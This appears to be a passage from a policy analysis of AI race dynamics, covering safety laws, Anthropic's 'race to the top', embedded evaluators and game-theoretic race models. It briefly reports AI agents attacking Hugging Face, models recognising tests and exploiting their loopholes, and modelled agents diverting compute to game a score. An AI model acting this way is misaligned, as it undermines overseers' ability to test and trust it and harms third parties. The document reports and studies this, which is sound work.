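A legal floor would change these results, even for companies already above it. If the law required at least 50, C would have to rise from 40 to 50, and A and B could then relax no further than 60 and 70. C's later cut to 25 would be illegal.

California's SB 53 does not set such a floor. Besides the transparency reports, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore enforces a company's commitments without dictating what they should be. A company could put a competitor clause in its framework, use it, and comply in full.

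Disclosure might even make such clauses easier to use. A and B must confirm that C does less before they relax, and a law that makes C publish its safety practices gives them the evidence. The same information also reaches customers and journalists, who may press C to improve. Which effect is stronger depends on whether C's customers care about its safety practices.

OpenAI and Anthropic have put their legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union in May 2026, though OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for its practices beyond the law. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rules on acceptable risk make no exception for when rivals are less careful. The rules also cover smaller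 disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI relaxed the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, the *Frontier Governance Framework* would still bind it. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable and can revise that document.

The EU comes closer to setting a minimum standard for all developers. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, with no exemption for a company whose rivals do less. The accompanying code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to set limits on acceptable risk and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been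 able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even in Europe, each company proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a line that is too lenient, but it has had only a few months to do so and has no common numerical standard for comparing companies. GovAI says the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in both California and the EU, which helps explain why the laws leave so much to the companies. Anthropic's policy recommends a stronger system than either law requires, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

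## Can competition raise safety standards?

Competition might raise safety standards as well as lower them. A developer with a reputation for care may win customers, recruits and the goodwill of regulators, and its rivals may copy its practices to win them back. Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this idea, known as a "race to the top".

### Anthropic's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traces the company's founding to the idea that competition can raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, he expects Anthropic's influence to spread in three ways. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match them.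 Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He describes the race to the top as setting an example of careful conduct and relying on "market-like forces" to spread it, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Lindblom would call this indirect manipulation, because Anthropic uses its recruits to influence its rivals. A rival that changes its policy just to stop losing candidates is adjusting parametrically.

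Recruits can probably judge a company's safety practices better than customers can. A researcher choosing between two offers can ask detailed questions, often knows people at both companies, and understands the answers. Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. He does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and other companies would then overrate its importance. Researchers who care about safety might also all end up at one company, leaving the others with little reason to compete for them.

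Amodei admits that the race to the top works better if the careful company is also the leader, but that a leader speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works when that company is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this concession weakens the case for being in front, since Anthropic encourages others to race on capabilities as well as on safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

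### When a precaution pays

The argument that competition can raise safety standards holds only if buyers can see how safe a product is, they value safety, and a failure hurts the company that caused it.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer c. It would bring in business worth v if every buyer could see it, but only a fraction p can. It also lowers the chance of a disaster by d, and a disaster would cost the developer L. The precaution pays if

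p × v + d × L > c.

Each condition corresponds to one term. Here p is how many buyers can see the precaution, v is how much they value it, and L is how much a failure hurts the company. Staff and regulators can also count as buyers, since their goodwill is worth money. The public gains d × H, where H is the harm to everyone, which can be far larger than L.

In the invented example below, each precaution costs $50 million, v is $200 million, L is $10 billion and H is $100 billion. The effective precautions cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

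| Precaution | Buyers who can see it | Gain to the developer | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, hidden | 0% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Effective, hard to see | 10% | $30 million | $100 million |
| Effective, easier to see | 30% | $70 million | $100 million |
| Useless, very visible | 50% | $100 million | nothing |

The developer would pay for only the last two. If it could afford just one, it would choose the useless one, because that brings in the most business. Competition over safety can therefore replace effective work with work that only looks good. Making the effective precautions easier to see would help, and so would showing that the useless one doesn't work.

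### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks look like a success for the race to the top. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three had the same basic structure, so Anthropic's version probably influenced the others.

But governments were asking developers for safety policies throughout. Britain invited the leading developers to publish them before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Google published its framework only days before the Seoul meeting.

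Meta and xAI are the clearest cases. Neither published a framework in the seventeen months after Anthropic's, and then both did in February 2025, the month of the deadline. If they had been losing customers or recruits to Anthropic for lack of one, they would probably have acted sooner and at different times. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. It seems likely that Anthropic supplied the model and governments got most of the industry to adopt it.

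Companies' safety planning varied in quality much more than one would infer from the number of documents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave seven developers in the summer of 2025 for their planning against existential dangers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, with a score of 1.0. Google DeepMind scored 0.77, OpenAI 0.67, Meta 0.33 and xAI 0.23. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not, both scored 0. The grades are only one institute's judgement, but on this measure signing alone earned a company no credit.

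Safety frameworks changed some decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July. Such safeguards do little for customers, so sales are unlikely to be the reason. The two companies probably weren't copying each other either, because their models had reached a similar level of ability and each company already had a written rule for it. Still, OpenAI might not have had such a rule if frameworks hadn't become normal. The frameworks also came to share weaknesses, such as letting a developer do less when a rival does.

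### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The second, more recent test began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He called the step unilateral and asked governments to make other developers match it.

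That day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The media scholar Dave Karpf notes that Elon Musk also praised Amodei's essay, though this did not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

By 15 October, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal AI tools. They also got company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

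OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

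| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Whatever each agreed assessment needs |
| Length | Continuing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

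NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks the four evaluators were good choices and welcomes the work, which OpenAI arranged voluntarily. One restriction is that Apollo's evaluators can publish what OpenAI's employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that meaningful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's.

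### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

OpenAI clearly followed Anthropic in what it promised, since Altman's pledge was a direct response to Amodei's. OpenAI's motive for the November agreements is less clear, because both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its pilot as meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

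OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite evaluators in. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, METR had already investigated that incident, and OpenAI had worked with Apollo before. In late September, Apollo wrote that it had spent the previous couple of months moving towards becoming an embedded evaluator, which suggests that some of the groundwork came before Amodei's essay. Apollo did not name the developers involved.

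OpenAI would probably have given outsiders more access in 2026 anyway, but Anthropic's pledge probably led OpenAI to promise more, and sooner. The Accord may then have made it easier for OpenAI to deliver less. A company that falls short of its rival's standard can point to a weaker one that it meets, and the standards that governments and companies agree on are usually weaker. The same thing happened with safety frameworks, which nearly all the large developers now have, though they differ greatly in strictness.

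The comparison should become easier because METR now works inside both companies. If it publishes similar assessments of each, customers, recruits and regulators could see differences that are hard to see in the companies' own reports.

### What the evaluators can tell the public

METR's reports on Anthropic show what deeper access adds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, although they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so a company's veto does not always prevent criticism.

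Two weeks later, METR published assessments based on much more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even a careful customer could not have learned this from the public risk report alone.

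Readers still have to take much of it on trust. In a companion assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, but it means competition limits the openness that a race to the top depends on.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check, arguing that it has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that it is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as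 a precedent, have legal powers that METR lacks. These criticisms apply more to METR's authority than to its findings, since it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

### A precaution by a challenger

A precaution that requires a company to give something up is better evidence of a race to the top than a document. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

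The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A model that scores 81 per cent could still help an attacker a great deal. But the method suits Moonshot's business, because the company published the model's weights in November and users can strip out safeguards such as refusals. It is harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned, though a determined user could train the model on the missing material.

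The precaution doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's standing. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the model led open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index in early December. There is no evidence that Moonshot was copying a rival, or that customers chose the model because of the omission. Companies that defend their own networks may prefer a model with better hacking skills. The episode shows that a challenger can take some precautions and stay competitive, but not whether competition rewards them. The evidence would be stronger if a second open-weight developer removed the same material.

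### Harm that falls on everyone

Even a fully informed customer has little reason to pay for safety that mostly protects strangers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a related problem among firms that use AI. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to scoring well on a task that is useless to the firm.

Market prices partly restrain the agents. When the agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. The agents care about the firm's profit as well as their score, so they divert less than they otherwise would.

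Diversion also raises the chance, q, of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. If firms keep a share ρ of their income when it happens, they keep 1 − q + ρq of it on average. With a 10 per cent chance of losing half, that is 95 per cent. The risk does not affect the agents' scores, so useful work becomes less attractive relative to diversion, and market discipline weakens as the danger grows. Each firm is too small to change q by itself, so it ignores its own contribution to the risk and may install more AI than is good for firms as a group.

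In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification that makes agents divert less. If they all spend more on it and keep the same AI capacity, people may be no better off, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Firms can help by jointly shifting a little spending from capacity to verification. This implies that a race to the top may achieve little if firms copy each other's checks but none slows its expansion of AI capacity.

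Pinter's model assumes many small firms, but a frontier developer is big enough to affect the danger and would suffer some of the harm. Pinter also asked leading AI models to suggest plausible values for his equations. With those values, the equations predicted little diversion and little extra risk for now.

### A reputation under attack

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories argue that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning against such AI. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist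 Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so the statement threatened a reputation it was relying on with investors as well as recruits. In one sense this is how a race to the top should work, since a reputation for safety restrains a company only if the company can lose it. However, much of the criticism concerned a promise that Anthropic had made and then withdrawn. A developer that never promised to pause could not be criticized for breaking its word, and rivals may conclude that promising less is less risky for them.

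Amodei gave the company's answer to this kind of charge in his essay of 30 November. He conceded that Anthropic had imperfectly handled the tension between leading the field and restraining it, and had made many mistakes. But he argued that its record supports the strategy, that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model.

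Karpf (2026) had made a different objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leading developer may sincerely want stricter rules and still benefit from them if they burden its challengers more.

### Why drug makers test

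Patients cannot see whether a medicine is safe, just as customers cannot see whether an AI model is. For a long time, competition did not solve this problem for medicines. In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent without testing whether it was safe, and more than 100 people died. No law required a test, and officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill had strong commercial reasons not to poison its customers, but they did not lead it to test the medicine.

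The following year Congress required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Regulators examine evidence that patients cannot assess themselves, and a company that skips the tests cannot sell the drug. A similar rule in the game from the first section would cut the payoff for brief testing to zero, so each developer would test fully whatever the other did.

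Liability is a second reason to be careful. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits. Regulatory approval of the drug did not protect the company from the claims.

Neither mechanism carries over easily to AI. A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, and they know which drug they took. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model and may not be able to prove which one the attacker used. The damage could also exceed the developer's total assets, in which case a court could not make it pay in full. Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough and wants regulation as well.

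Approval is harder for AI models than for drugs. Drug trials take years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing major models about every two months. Unlike a drug, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Drug makers cannot choose their regulator, and this feature would be easier to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also suggests a system for rating evaluators and assigning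 them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient one.

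## How much speed and risk does rivalry add in formal models?

A modeller can measure how much speed and risk rivalry adds by removing the rivals, or the reward for beating them, and solving the model again. Nobody can make that comparison with the real AI industry in 2026. In the models below, each developer chooses once, taking the others' choices as given, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. They are therefore the closest formal counterpart of parametric adjustment, though they describe only the end point of the developers' reactions to one another, not the steps leading to it.

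### A leader and a runner-up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

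A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then expects a payoff of about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays when

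s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below its lead divided by the enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that it chooses exactly that limit.

When enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

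With the lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1. If both had agreed on complete safety, the leader would still have won, and their expected payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because each gets a fifth of what it could have had.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The last case is plausible because a company may know exactly how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

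The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

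In every row, risk is higher when teams know more. A team that knows nothing about its position takes less risk because it could spoil a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team seldom wins. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader has to take risks if a rival is close behind.

The result does not always hold, because full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge if capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile. The zeros in the table also depend on the assumed range of capabilities. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, teams would gain more by cutting corners, and two teams with an enmity of 1 would face a 50 per cent chance of disaster even with no information about capabilities.

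The model also assumes that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Revealing capabilities may then show rivals that they are close, which leads them to cut corners, or that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less. Sharing this information does more harm than good only when small leads usually decide the race. In AI they often don't, since customers can switch when a better model comes out.

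Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could therefore affect the race in either direction. If their reports showed that one company was well ahead, that company could take more precautions without losing its lead, but a report that two companies were almost level might lead them to take fewer.

### Splitting the industry among more firms

In the table, five teams are more dangerous than two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

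They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from AGI. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

In an invented example, three equal firms compete for a prize worth 100. When the technology arrives, there is a 60 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Otherwise, one of them takes the prize. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.4 × 33.3 − 0.6 × 100, or about −47. A firm that quits while the others continue expects −60 if its departure does not change the risk. So each firm stays, though all three would do better if they all quit and got 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025)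 describes a similar "suicide region", in which competitive pressure forces firms to invest as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

A rule that binds everyone can be in a firm's interest, because it removes the pressure to match rivals. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

Limiting the firms' resources does not reliably reduce the risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, part of the extra money goes to safety and the race may become safer, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain.

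### Gan's model of the takeoff period

These results give the direction of effects, not their size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much speed and risk rivalry might add. The model follows three equal labs through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

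Each lab's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. A lab chooses what share of its compute to use for research that makes models more capable, and keeps that share for the whole period. It always uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 45 per cent to customers.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of running a model at its present level of ability, from step hazard, the danger of building a more capable successor that may behave in unforeseen ways. State hazard grows with every month, and step hazard grows with every advance in capability. Safety research lowers both. In Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

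Slowing down therefore lets a lab learn more about safety before it reaches each level, with the drawback that the lab spends more months there.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and a year's lead over a rival multiplies by about 2.5 its odds of winning against that rival.

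### Why a racing lab refuses to wait

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, the total hazard over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. Each lab has a hurdle, the smallest reduction in H that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. The hurdle can be calculated from what the lab gains by arriving a month sooner.

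The lab gets its money a month earlier, which is worth 0.25 per cent of its value at Gan's discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3 to 35 per cent. Its expected value was originally 2B, made up of its own business and a third of the prize, and the better odds add about 0.05B, or 2.5 per cent. The total gain is 2.75 per cent.

Hurrying adds danger, but each lab produces only a third of the industry's hazard. If all three labs hurrying by a month would raise H by V, one lab hurrying by a month raises it by V/3. The lab waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least about 8.3 per cent.

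For N labs with a monthly discount rate r, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ, here 0.075, measures how much a month's lead matters and π, here 0.5, is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent. Of this, 0.25 is ordinary discounting. The other 0.50 comes from the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others and that it therefore ignores. The contest for the prize contributes 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

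If a common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint value, no lab gains on the others by speeding up, and the labs take all the danger into account. Their joint hurdle is 0.25 per cent, about one thirty-third of the hurdle for a racing lab.

The contest is worth only 2.5 per cent to a lab, but this becomes 7.5 per cent in the hurdle because the lab ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. The contest appears to explain almost the entire result because these two forces multiply each other.

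### The race against a common rule

The table gives Gan's main results. The 37 months comes from the arrival formula below it.

| Situation | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Same, but no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
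| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A common rule with no limit on delay would make the takeoff nearly four times as long and cut risk by 69 percentage points. The labs would choose this rule if they could bind one another, so the race leaves them worse off by their own standards.

A research share of 0.06 per cent sounds like a permanent halt, yet the takeoff still finishes in under six years. The arrival time T, in months, follows from

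2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x),

where x is the research share in per cent. With x = 0.06 the right-hand side is about 54, which gives 69 months. Compute has by then grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than all the compute a lab had at the start. If chip supplies stopped growing so quickly, the same rule would take far longer.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points, or 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65 per cent.

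### Fewer rivals, lone restraint and open publication

With two labs instead of three, the hurdle falls to 5.0 per cent, each lab spends 11 per cent of its compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, labs go as fast as they can and the chance is 81 per cent. Risk also rises with the number of labs in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, although there the labs divide a fixed pool, while here each has its own full supply of compute. In Gan's calculations for up to five labs, risk rises if every additional lab brings its own danger, though each lab may then race less hard.

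One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. If one lab cuts its research only to 10 per cent, the chance is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do so.

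When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But each extra month of lead also raises their chance of winning by more than before, because odds are easiest to shift when a contest is nearly even. With a large prize, the first effect is stronger and the others slow down too. With a smaller one, they speed up if one lab slows slightly. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

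Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they found that if one firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, competitors should slow too, and everyone may gain. In both models, restraint can spread, but it remains unclear whether it spreads far enough to be worthwhile for a company. Firms in both models also decide only once, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. No firm can therefore slow down for a few months to see whether others follow.

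In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, because no lab can then gain a lead. Progress at one lab also speeds up the others equally, so each lab bears the full danger of its own work in proportion to the time it saves. The hurdle drops to 0.25 per cent, and the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

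Gan stresses that real releases fall short of this. Publishing with a delay restores part of the head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. The model also counts only catastrophes in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. It leaves out the risk of giving powerful methods to terrorists or hostile states, which makes openness look safer than it would be.

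Requiring more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but racing labs offset some of the gain by raising their research share. If each lab must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, that share rises from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the requirement allows, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4.1 per cent.

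Gan therefore finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not slow the race in the model. Its signatories accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could make development safer by leading labs to do more or better safety research. But when Gan makes safety research more productive in the model, labs race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory would have the same limitation. The model does not represent the audits, so it provides no evidence on how many dangerous faults auditors would catch.

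### Which results depend on the inputs

The model's most striking numbers are assumptions. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that this choice is an equilibrium.

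The model shows that if the danger is this great and labs still choose this speed, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain their choice. A very attractive prize could explain it, but so could other factors, such as executives thinking the danger is much smaller. The model therefore does not show that labs race this hard or that the prize matters this much.

Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the first run. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

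If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, a 50 per cent research share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. A month of delay then adds so little safety that discounting and the externality alone push labs past 50 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so their figures are not directly comparable with this threshold, but many people in the industry may hold beliefs under which Gan's main explanation fails.

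Even then, rivals go faster than they would jointly choose. If the risk at full speed is 5 per cent, another month of delay at a 50 per cent research share would lower H by 0.31 per cent. That exceeds the common hurdle of 0.25 per cent, so a common rule would require the delay, but three labs would not delay for less than 0.75 per cent, even without a prize. This difference would disappear only at a risk of about 4 per cent, where a common rule would also allow full speed.

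The calibration also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and hurrying through them is more attractive. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent half their compute on research would do better by almost stopping or by going flat out. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, labs go flat out. The calibration works for longer takeoffs. At 36 months, racing still carries a 75 per cent risk by assumption, and the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

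The most important assumption is that AI becomes safer with time. Gan derives the rate of safety learning from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, the 40 per cent risk that might remain under strict regulation. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

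It also matters when the extra time comes. In Gan's model a lab keeps the same research share throughout, but the AI Futures Project warns that a constant limit on compute adds most of its extra months while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful near the end, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A rule that tightened as models improved might therefore do better than Gan's, with less total delay.

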